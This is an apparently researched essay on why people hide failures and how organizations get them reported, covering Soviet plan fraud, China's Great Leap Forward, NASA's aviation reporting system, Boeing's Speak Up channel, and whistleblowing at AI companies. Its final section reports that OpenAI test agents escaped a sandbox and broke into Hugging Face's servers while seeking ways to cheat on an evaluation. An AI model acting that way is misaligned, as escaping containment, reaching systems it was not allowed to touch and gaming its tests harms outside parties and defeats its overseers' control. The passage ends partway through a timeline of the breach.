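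Superiors also had legitimate reasons to protect a manager who broke the rules. The plan was often impossible to fulfil legally, so even loyal managers broke rules to get the work done. A superior usually couldn't tell them from managers who broke rules to enrich themselves, and if he punished too hastily he might lose a capable and loyal director. Some officials preferred subordinates with a compromising past because they were easier to control.

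*Plan, siphoning and corruption in the Soviet command economy* (Harrison and Kim, 2001) gives another reason for planners to tolerate illegal trading. In their model, managers use corruptly obtained resources to produce more real output, and so fulfil the plan more honestly. If planners had stopped all illegal trading, they might therefore have received more false reports.

### Short campaigns and long periods of tolerance

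The 1946 decree soon lost its force. In Russia, the number of trials fell every month from October 1946 to January 1947, and by June the Russian justice minister was asking for permission to stop reporting because there were so few new cases. The campaign against plan fraud was also tiny by Soviet standards. By comparison, courts sentenced more than 5,000 people for bribery in 1947, and in 1948 they jailed more than 300,000 for at least six years under a new law on the theft of state property. The government did not crack down on plan fraud again until 1961.

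During the campaign, judges treated collusion as an offense in itself. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant in a case added about five months to the average sentence and about a year to the longest one. That gave anyone who joined a fraud a strong reason to keep it secret. The size of the fraud affected sentences less consistently.

Between campaigns, the party was lenient. About four in five of the party investigations ended in a transfer to another post or a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven, although the frauds they examined cost the state on average more than ten times as much as those that had gone to trial.

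Trial records give some evidence that important people were punished more lightly for plan fraud, but party investigations do not. A Soviet statistical official complained in 1989 that plan fraud was attacked less forcefully the more significant the target was. At trial, sentences were lighter in Russia than in the other republics, or lighter near Moscow, depending on how Harrison measured them. He suggests that these defendants had better connections or that the government valued them more. In the party investigations, penalties had no detectable relationship to the size of the fraud, the number of people involved, the method or the distance from Moscow. The party was lenient with almost everyone, so it had little room to favor the powerful.

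A director who had missed his target was therefore certain to lose his bonus if he reported honestly, but only risked punishment if he lied. Hardly anyone went to prison for lying, so the threat of prison could not outweigh the loss of the bonus. Suppose the bonus is 30 percent of a month's salary, and a reprimand for fraud would trouble him as much as losing 10 percent. He will lie even if he is sure to be reprimanded. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a campaign will catch him and send him to prison, which he dreads as much as losing 100 months' salary, his expected loss from lying rises to 20 percent of a month's salary, which is still less than the bonus.

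### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Soviet leaders knew that official reports were unreliable, and relied partly on whistleblowers, insiders who reported wrongdoing outside the official chain. In the late 1950s, the party control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year from party members about injustices and abuses. Whistleblowers had plenty to report because almost everyone had broken some rule.

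In the 1980s, Nicholas Lampert studied what happened to such people. According to Harrison's summary of his work, leaders praised them in principle but gave them few rewards and failed to protect them. They usually complained about colleagues and immediate bosses, who were much closer than the authorities in Moscow and normally retaliated. Many fellow workers saw them as spies for the state. The 1947 law on theft made it a crime not to inform on others, which suggests that the government knew how reluctant people were to do so.

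Stalin also assigned a small group of planning, statistical, party-discipline and police agencies to tell him the truth. These were the redundant channels Downs recommended, and they exposed frauds. Investigators often had the false output removed from the plan figures. This is one reason Harrison thinks plan fraud is unlikely to have distorted estimates of long-run Soviet growth, though it may have distorted estimates for individual years.

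The agencies were much worse at acting on what they learned. In 1961, the control commission admitted that it had received warnings about fraud in agriculture but had not put them together or told the party's central committee. By then, one of the regions involved had become a national embarrassment.

### The Riazan meat affair

In late 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption per person, which required national meat deliveries to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. He chose Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, to lead the campaign. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs what happened there from party archives.

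The reports Khrushchev had received gave him good reason to choose the region. Riazan had apparently tripled its milk production per farm between 1953 and 1958, and he wanted it to do the same with meat. But local officials had falsified some of the milk figures, so an earlier fraud helped to bring about the impossible target through the ratchet effect, in which good results lead to higher targets.

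On December 30, 1958, the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons of meat for 1959, about one and a half times the plan. The regional party leader, Aleksei Larionov, telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later, an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the pledge to 150,000 tons. Larionov agreed, and the new figure soon appeared on the front page of *Pravda*, the party newspaper.

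By October the region was running out of cattle. Larionov set up a "meat commission", whose members rang district party secretaries in the early hours to demand more. At an emergency meeting, he went around the secretaries asking each whether he would fulfil the plan. His allies said yes first, and the rest followed. One of those present recalled that nobody ever asked them how they would do it. On December 16, 1959, the region announced that it had reached 150,000 tons. Investigators later worked out what the total contained:

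| What Riazan counted | Tons |
|---|---|
| Meat that the region really produced | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, often at high prices | 39,500 |
| Cattle left on farms to fatten, some counted twice and some invented | 31,200 |
| False receipts for meat resold to the farms and counted again | 16,800 |

Buying meat elsewhere was legal. The government had also allowed farms to count thin cattle before they were ready for slaughter, so officials could more easily believe, or claim, that they were following the rules. Only the false receipts were plainly criminal, and Gorlizki thinks the investigators underestimated them.

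Several people tried to warn Moscow. In spring 1959, inspectors from the agriculture ministry found deception on 11 state farms. Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow, and the inquiry stopped. In October, a senior statistician became suspicious when 26,000 tons of meat appeared within ten days, and sent two officials to investigate. Larionov demanded that they leave, and their office recalled them.

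In April 1960, Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev and the party control commission about the circulating receipts and asked where the meat was. Five weeks later, the district party secretary held a meeting at which 13 speakers called Evtiukhin a drunkard and a moral degenerate and demanded his expulsion from the party. More than 60 local dignitaries signed a statement calling him a slanderer, and he backed down. When a similar warning came from another district, about 60 people there signed a letter denying it. Averkii Aristov, the senior party official who dealt with Riazan, later asked, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" Officials in Moscow treated the signatures as 60 independent reports, although all the signatories were under pressure from the same party secretary.

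Larionov pledged 200,000 tons for 1960, but the region had slaughtered its herds and its collective farms owed almost 350 million rubles. Other regions had copied the scheme, and they couldn't all fill their plans by buying each other's meat. Larionov killed himself on September 22, 1960, just before his dismissal. Five leading officials in Riazan lost their party membership, but prosecutors charged nobody there. In May 1961, the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. The party also removed more regional leaders than at any other time after Stalin. When Khrushchev's colleagues deposed him in 1964, they cited Riazan against him.

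The lies may even have limited the damage. Harrison notes that Larionov could have met more of the plan honestly only by slaughtering more animals, which would have left consumers worse off in later years. But the false reports also kept Khrushchev from learning that his target was impossible, so this argument justifies lying only when an honest objection is impossible.

### A harsher boss and fewer false receipts

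Larionov frightened officials, who joked that he would hang them from hooks in his office ceiling if they missed the target. But fear alone does not explain why so many people risked forging documents. Gorlizki argues that they did so because they trusted each other, and supports this by comparing Riazan with Kirov, another farming region under great pressure to deliver meat.

Kirov's party leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as much of a bully as Larionov, and he carried out his threats. In 1954 and 1955 he replaced 40 district party secretaries in a region with 42 districts. Larionov mostly kept his secretaries, promoted the most useful ones and boasted that no party official under him had received a reprimand in five years. His long-standing allies ran all five of the Riazan districts with the most false receipts.

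In 1959, Kirov submitted less than 1,000 tons of meat on false receipts, compared with at least 16,800 in Riazan. It also counted about a tenth as many unready cattle as Riazan did. More information leaked out of Kirov, too. Moscow received 5,281 complaints from the region in 1960, many of them about Pcheliakov, and his opponents there began their own inquiries into false reporting before Moscow knew of the problem.

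Officials in 19 of Kirov's 28 districts still padded their figures in 1960 despite Pcheliakov's harshness, but it made them reluctant to rely on one another for the more dangerous frauds. Two regions are too few to establish the cause, and Larionov also had better protection in Moscow, which could explain much of the difference. Still, the comparison adds to the research on trust that Barndt reviewed, in which subordinates who trusted their superior reported more accurately. Larionov's allies had little need to deceive him, but their trust in him made it easier for all of them to deceive Moscow.

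### Were large frauds rare?

Records from the Soviet archives cast doubt on how dangerous large deceptions were for managers. Frauds covering a fifth of the plan could run for months, and the managers responsible often kept their careers. Before the archives opened, researchers relied on the Soviet press and on interviews with emigrants, who mostly described small deceptions as common and large ones as dangerous and therefore rare. "Everyone is checking up all the time," a former ministry official told them. Most of these emigrants had held junior posts and knew of large frauds only at second hand.

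It is harder to say how often large frauds happened. The control commission took up only about a tenth of the complaints it received in the late 1950s, probably the more serious ones, and the Russian authorities summarized only a quarter of their 121 trials. The averages therefore describe the frauds that officials thought worth examining. Eighty-eight cases in 20 years, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, could mean that large frauds were rare or that most escaped notice. Harrison argues that there must have been many more small frauds than large ones, partly because 34 percent of scientists admit in surveys to minor misconduct and only 2 percent to fabricating data. Soviet directors may not have behaved like scientists, but the emigrants also thought small frauds were common.

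The evidence for changes over time is somewhat better. Party cases peaked during the war, around 1952, and in 1960. Fraud itself seems to have increased in those years, because each extra case in a year went with an average loss more than 10 percent higher. If the peaks had been crackdowns, investigators would have been pursuing smaller offenses than usual, and the average loss should have fallen. Harrison thinks managers copied one another, since the peaks do not match changes in economic conditions. Harrison has published the coded cases and statistical logs in *Soviet Plan Fraud*, so other researchers can check these results.

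### Career incentives in China's Great Leap Forward

China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrialization, began in 1958 and led to a famine that killed between 16 and 30 million people. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tested whether ambition made provincial leaders take too much grain from the peasants. They compared full members of the party's Central Committee with alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. In provinces under alternate members, excess grain procurement was about 3 percent higher, and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.1 per thousand people.

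These figures are no longer safe to use. According to the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023), the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, found a larger difference when he compared leaders ranked close to the boundary between the two groups, but he was one of the original researchers, so this is not independent confirmation. Procurement is also only indirect evidence about reporting, since an ambitious leader could seize too much grain while reporting the harvest accurately.

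*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), lists 22 Chinese provinces, all of which exaggerated their 1958 grain output, by between 13 percent in Jilin and 308 percent in Shandong. Villages competed to announce record harvests, and the highest claimed rice yield rose from 3,275 jin per mu (about 24 tons per hectare) in July to 60,437 (about 450) in September. In 1959 the harvest fell by 15 percent, but the government took more grain from the provinces than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tons.

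To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues looked at what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry peasants, and by 1959 they were selling back more where the famine was worse. The central government decided how much to move between provinces, and did not favor the worst-hit ones until 1961. The most natural reading is that the provinces knew and Beijing did not, though Beijing might also have behaved this way if it knew and put industry first. Fan and colleagues reply that Beijing had lowered its demands after floods in 1954 and reversed its policies in 1961, so it was able and willing to respond when it understood the problem. Still, a few reports of grain shortages did reach Beijing in 1959. Beijing told the local officials to find their own solutions, and several months later they reported that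 the problem was under control.

Officials had seen Mao punish people who spoke up. He had purged provincial leaders for caution in 1958, and in 1959 he purged his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, for a letter that criticized the campaign and the false harvest reports. Peng had caused neither, so he was punished for reporting them. Beijing also had few other ways to check the harvest figures. The government had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed the shortage, and the newspapers printed only good news. Local statistical offices answered to the provincial leaders whose figures they were supposed to verify. Xue Muqiao, a former director of the National Bureau of Statistics, advised the heads of these offices to report whatever would please those leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them.

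## What has made people report failures

Organizations that want to hear about failures can change what people lose by reporting them, the route a report takes, or who does the reporting. Aviation regulators have used the first approach for decades. Pilots who promptly report their own mistakes can avoid the penalty.

### How large the discount has to be

The engineer concealed the faulty heater switch because reporting it carried a penalty of 10, while concealing it carried a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 30, or 6 on average. Kaplow and Shavell show that an authority can get people in her position to report failures without making them less careful. It sets the penalty for a reported failure at or slightly below the average penalty for a hidden one, which is 6 in her case.

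Suppose that thorough checks would cost her 2 in extra effort and cut the chance of a faulty switch from 50 percent to 10 percent. She makes the checks if they save her more than 2 in expected penalties:

| Penalty for a reported failure | What she does about a failure | What the checks save her | Does she make the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Conceals it, at an average cost of 6 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | Yes |
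| 6 | Reports it | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | Yes |
| 3 | Reports it | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | No |
| 0 | Reports it | 0 | No |

Critics object that immunity weakens deterrence, and in this example full immunity does. With no penalty, only conscience or pride in her work would make her check the switch. A penalty between 5 and 6 gets her both to check it and to make the report.

The discount for owning up has to be larger when discovery is less likely. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the discount must be at least 80 percent. A manager who halves the penalty for people who own up will hear only from those who think they have at least an even chance of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell think that many real discounts are too small for this reason.

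A single discount also can't suit everyone. If a colleague's fault has only a 5 percent chance of being discovered, his average penalty for concealing it is 1.5, so he will not report it for a penalty of 6. He would report it if the penalty were lowered to 1.5, but the engineer would then stop making her checks. The faults that are hardest to discover, such as those that take years to appear, therefore require the lowest penalties for reporting, which weaken the incentive to check the most.

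### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

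The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. It expected pilots to distrust a program run by the agency that could suspend their licenses, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, so it asked the space agency NASA to handle the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it works:

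1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a written account. To qualify for the immunity, the person must do so within 10 days of the violation, or of the day they learned or should have learned of it.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, an analyst may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name, with a time stamp as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
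4. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, but it has no power to order a correction.

The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in another way, for example from an air traffic controller, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but a pilot who produces the stamped strip pays no fine and keeps their license. This waiver covers only inadvertent violations. It excludes crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence, as well as anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

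Filing a report takes a pilot little effort and protects against suspension. Suppose the FAA has a 20 percent chance of learning of a violation, and the pilot's loss would be 30 from a suspension, 5 from a violation on the record, and 0.5 from filling in the form. A pilot who doesn't file risks both the suspension and the record, an expected loss of 0.2 × 35 = 7. A pilot who files risks only the record, so the expected loss, including the form, is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5. Unlike the authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the FAA gives up the chance to identify who was at fault so that it can learn what went wrong.

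The program therefore gives pilots less to fear from a violation. But they still have strong reasons to be careful, because they are on board the aircraft and cannot rely on the waiver again for five years once they have needed it.

The insurance does not help a pilot who is sure that nobody else noticed the mistake. Figures from a related program suggest that people often report such mistakes anyway. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a scheme that their employer runs with the FAA and often a union. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 1,458 events in its program for charter operators that year. The foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) counts 57 events in the first quarter of 2025 that could have come to light without a report, such as those in which a controller had warned the pilot of a possible violation.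 That was about one in six of an average quarter's events, and the number later fell below 30. Some of the people who reported the other events may have done so because they could not tell whether anyone had noticed.

### Honest error and recklessness

The waiver follows what safety specialists call just culture, under which people are held accountable for reckless or deliberate acts but not punished for honest mistakes. This is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which acts were honest mistakes, usually after things have gone wrong.

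Pilots have lost the waiver for deliberate violations and also for conduct that was not deliberate. In a ruling published by Justia, a federal court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher because his violation had been deliberate, although the FAA had not used his report. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board agreed with a judge that a pilot's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent. That pilot did not qualify for the waiver, despite not having meant to break the rules.

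These rulings do not make filing a report dangerous, because the FAA can't use the report as evidence. An employee who reports to her own company has no such protection. Suppose the company never punishes honest errors, but imposes a penalty of 30 for recklessness and for any failure it finds an employee has hidden. The engineer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that her manager will call her mistake reckless, so her expected penalty for reporting is 7.5. Her expected penalty for concealment is still 6, based on a 20 percent chance of discovery, so she conceals an error that the company might well have forgiven. With these penalties, she reports only if she thinks a harsh verdict is less likely than discovery. A just culture therefore depends on employees being able to predict the verdict, and a written policy does little to help them if it leaves the decision to an angry manager.

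### A hundred thousand reports a year

Another objection to immunity is that easy reporting produces many trivial reports. NASA's system received about 400 reports a month at first, 8,841 a month in 2023, and generally more than 10,000 a month by 2026. Staffing did not always keep pace. Linda Connell, a former director of the system, told InvestigateWest that reports were hitting records every day while funding had been flat since 1997. She had about 10 part-time experts to review them. The 2023 volume was 408 reports per working day, so if each report were read twice, ten reviewers would each have to read about 82 a day.

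NASA's analysts cope by putting every report into a broad category, grouping those about the same event, and selecting only some for detailed study. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. The other reports may still be useful, because one that looks minor alone may matter once several others describe the same problem. Taken alone, the near miss before the TWA crash might have looked like one crew's confusion.

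Kaplow and Shavell accept part of the objection. In their model, inviting reports is worthwhile only if it saves more on investigations than it costs in paperwork, so an authority may do better not to ask for reports of the least harmful acts. Their example is improper left turns by drivers. But the calculation leaves out what the authority learns from reports, and the purpose of NASA's system is to learn from them.

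It is much harder to show that the reports have made flying safer. NASA can point to particular corrections. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway, and the FAA found and began correcting a chart that disagreed with the one its controllers used. NASA also credits the reports with helping to shape the 1981 rule against nonessential activity in the cockpit at critical moments. But it concedes that no one can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

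The number of reports is not enough to establish what made people report failures. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim based on them alone. The annual total also depends partly on how much people fly. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

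The charter program offers some evidence of no effect. Altitude deviations and aircraft coming too close together made up 31 to 33 percent of its reports each year from 2024 to 2026. The Air Charter Safety Foundation concludes that the underlying pattern of risk has not changed. Total risk could still have fallen if every kind of event became rarer at the same rate. The foundation sees a fall in the number of reports in 2025 as encouraging, but it is also watching for "reporting fatigue", in which people stop bothering to report.

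### A channel that employees did not trust

Giving people another way to report can help even if the penalties stay the same. An anonymous line hides the reporter's identity from anyone who might retaliate, and a hotline to another department bypasses an immediate superior who might suppress the report.

Anonymity protects people poorly when few of them know the facts. If only four people saw a switch fail, a vindictive manager has a one in four chance of guessing who reported it, and could also punish all four. Anonymity makes it hard to question or thank the reporter, too. NASA's method avoids some of these problems because its analysts know the reporter's identity long enough to ask questions.

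Boeing had a channel of this kind, called Speak Up, from 2019. After two crashes of its 737 MAX, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture. An expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its findings appear in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* of February 2024.

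Employees told the panel that they doubted Speak Up's anonymity. They did not know which of several reporting systems to use, and those who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. The company could assign a report to a manager in the reporter's own chain of command, who might have a say in the reporter's pay, promotion or discipline. Some employees hesitated to file reports because they feared retaliation.

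Most preferred to tell their own manager instead. That can work well in a team with psychological safety, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded these concerns or resolved them systematically, so a warning could still go no further than the first layer of management.

Boeing had also tried to teach its staff about just culture, but most of the employees interviewed had no practical grasp of it. The company's slogan for good conduct was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. Two employees who had argued with supervisors about safety for six months told their union they were afraid their complaints to Speak Up would be ignored, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing called their allegations unsubstantiated.

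Boeing's machinists in Washington state already had an Aviation Safety Action Program, and the panel recommended one at every site. The engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), proposed such a program in January 2024 and complained that Boeing's counterproposal would severely restrict it. SPEEA was a party to the negotiation, so this is one side's account.

The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) says that employees can now follow the progress of their own reports, and that the company no longer assigns a report to the direct manager of the person who filed it. The panel had recommended an investigation process independent enough to give employees confidence. Excluding only the direct manager is a narrower promise, since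 a more senior manager in the same chain may also have reason to protect a project.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) says that Speak Up reports rose more than 500 percent in the first two months of that year from the same months of 2023, and calls this a sign of progress. AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asks whether the increase reflected a better culture or only a burst of concern after the accident.

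Boeing received 220 percent more reports in 2024 than in 2023, or 3.2 times as many. If reports arrived at a steady rate in 2023, the last ten months of 2024 brought at most 2.6 times as many as the same months a year earlier, compared with at least six times as many in January and February. Much of the surge therefore faded, but reporting stayed well above its old level. Continuing publicity, new training, the changes to Speak Up and a real increase in defects could each explain why it stayed high.

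Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that 79 percent of staff surveyed in November 2025 were proud to work there, and that employees still wanted leaders to be more visible, listen and take action. It gives no figure for how many feel safe reporting a problem, which would be a more useful, direct measure of trust. A year later, in Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026), the company's safety chief said Boeing needed to stay close to factory workers to keep difficult information flowing as production increased.

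### Inspectors who depend on those they inspect

A company can send somebody else to look for a failure instead of persuading the engineer to report it. An auditor who had no part in designing the switch cannot be punished for its failure and earns no bonus from an on-time launch. Audits also make the fault more likely to be discovered, which gives the engineer a reason to report it first.

Both benefits depend on the auditor's independence, but the people being inspected often have some control over the auditor's career. Boeing is again a well-documented example. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every design and aircraft, so it authorizes more than 1,000 Boeing employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. These employees, called unit members, still receive their salaries from Boeing.

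The FAA alleged that Boeing managers outside the inspection program unduly pressured or interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during the inspection of a 787 in February 2020. Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle the two cases, according to the FAA. In 2021 Boeing moved the program's administration away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson unit members could take their concerns to.

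The expert panel thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. Some engineers in the program still reported to their old supervisors in practice. Company supervisors also took part in the annual audits of unit members' work for the FAA. In some disputes, FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled a unit member without consulting that person.

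The panel's interviews also suggest that independence can make people less willing to talk. Some unit members and design engineers had become reluctant to discuss whether a design met the rules, because a heated conversation might look like interference. An inspector who keeps too much distance may miss problems that a colleague would have mentioned.

Surveys by an outside company show some improvement. The share of Boeing's unit members who perceived interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. About 600 people answered in 2024, so more than 50 still perceived interference. A third of those invited did not answer, and some may have been afraid to.

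The FAA (2025) found, for example, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the unit member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for this and hundreds of other violations between September 2023 and February 2024, after the reorganization. Boeing paid that amount in 2026, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

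In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) notes that the FAA is meanwhile returning more authority to Boeing to certify its own aircraft, which will make safety depend more on inspectors Boeing employs.

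## How safety concerns have been received inside AI companies

Like Boeing, AI companies rely on their own employees to find dangerous faults. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind all pay researchers to test AI models before release, and these researchers may see a danger months before anyone outside does. Research on other organizations supports four predictions about what happens when they report one:

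1. Warnings that would delay a launch are the costliest to give. They force managers to break promises to superiors or customers, and they annoy every colleague whose success depends on the date.
2. Large shareholdings and strong competition raise that cost. A delay may let a rival go first, which costs everyone who owns shares.
3. Staff who are not responsible for a product report its faults more freely, because nobody can punish them for the failure itself. Park and colleagues found that people were readier to report trouble when an outside vendor had caused it.
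4. A visible dismissal makes other employees quieter. Morrison and Milliken argue that people judge the risk of speaking up from stories about what happened to others, whether or not the stories are accurate.

These predictions give the direction of each effect but not its size.

### What shares do to a warning

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which employees usually earn in stages. Suppose a researcher has shares worth $2 million. Half have vested, meaning they are hers to keep, and she would lose the other half if the company dismissed her. If she thinks giving a warning carries a 5 percent chance of dismissal, she would expect to lose $50,000 on average by giving one.

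But an accident would also cost her money. Suppose the fault she has found has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that halves the share price. The disaster would cost her $1 million, so her expected loss is $100,000. She gains by warning her superiors if they are certain to act, but she is better off keeping quiet if she thinks there is less than an even chance that they will.

Doubling her shareholding would double both sums, so she would still need at least an even chance. Shares therefore discourage speaking up mainly among people who expect their superiors to ignore them, and give those who expect a hearing more reason to speak.

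### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of people who refused. The agreements also barred those who signed from mentioning them. These terms made it harder for former employees to criticize the company, though having vested shares should have made this easier, since they no longer depended on it. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on the news site Vox.

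When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. That August he told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" within OpenAI on people who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. If he did not know about the clause, upward reporting had failed, because the staff who handled departures knew. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise.

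The agreements are good evidence that a company used shares to discourage criticism, but it is hard to tell from them how much criticism this prevented, because the people who signed could not say that they had held any back.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to encourage open criticism, and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

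All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while most of those who had left gave theirs. One would expect this if current employees had more to lose, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have punished them.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that disclosing an AI company's confidential information can be dangerous, and that the proposal would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. The signatories had tried to limit this by requiring people to use other processes first. But under the proposal, the employee who wants to disclose would decide when those processes had failed. If the company decided instead, it could keep a concern internal indefinitely by never admitting that they had failed.

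### The channels that companies have published

In reply to the letter, OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline. Later in 2024 it published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which describes how employees can report problems and prohibits retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards its models need, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, urges employees to speak up, offers a helpline and prohibits retaliation.

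Boeing made similar promises about its Speak Up program, but employees still doubted its anonymity and feared retaliation. A reporting channel's success depends on who investigates the reports and what happens to them, and a written policy only partly settles these questions. Anthropic's route to the board is a useful safeguard because the officer can't control an investigation into their own conduct.

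Many of these channels also suit reports of misconduct better than technical doubts. An employee who thinks a test needs closer monitoring may not be able to point to any rule the company has broken, so she is more likely to write to the people running the test.

### Two e-mailed warnings

In 2026, two OpenAI employees told executives they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. Months later, the company's models broke into another firm's servers. The New York Times saw the e-mails, and its report also appears in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

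The employees said no extra security measures followed. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes that passage and compares the case to the Ford Pinto. In both cases a schedule took priority, but at OpenAI two people wrote to top executives about their concern, while an unnamed Ford official thought nobody had dared to tell Lee Iacocca about the Pinto's flaw.

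The executives' reply supports the prediction that warnings meet the most resistance when they threaten a launch date, and e-mails from the time are stronger evidence than later recollections. But the executives resisted by not acting, and the report does not describe any penalty for the two employees. The case is therefore better evidence that warnings had no effect than that employees were afraid to give them, so immunity for people who report problems would not have helped.

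The warnings may not have reached Altman. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. The same account describes outside security researchers who found flaws that exposed OpenAI's internal messages and code. These researchers could speak up without risking a job at OpenAI, but they said the company at first dismissed their reports too.

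### How the Hugging Face breach became known

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's incident report, the models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves in an isolated environment, or sandbox, that should have kept them off the internet. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

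CyberScoop notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the behavior behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The public learned of these events in a different order from the one in which they happened:

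| What happened | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees warn executives about poor monitoring | Months before the breach | September 29 | The New York Times |
| An internal team sees models reach the internet | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI |
| An alert fails to stop the evaluation | June | August 26 | OpenAI |
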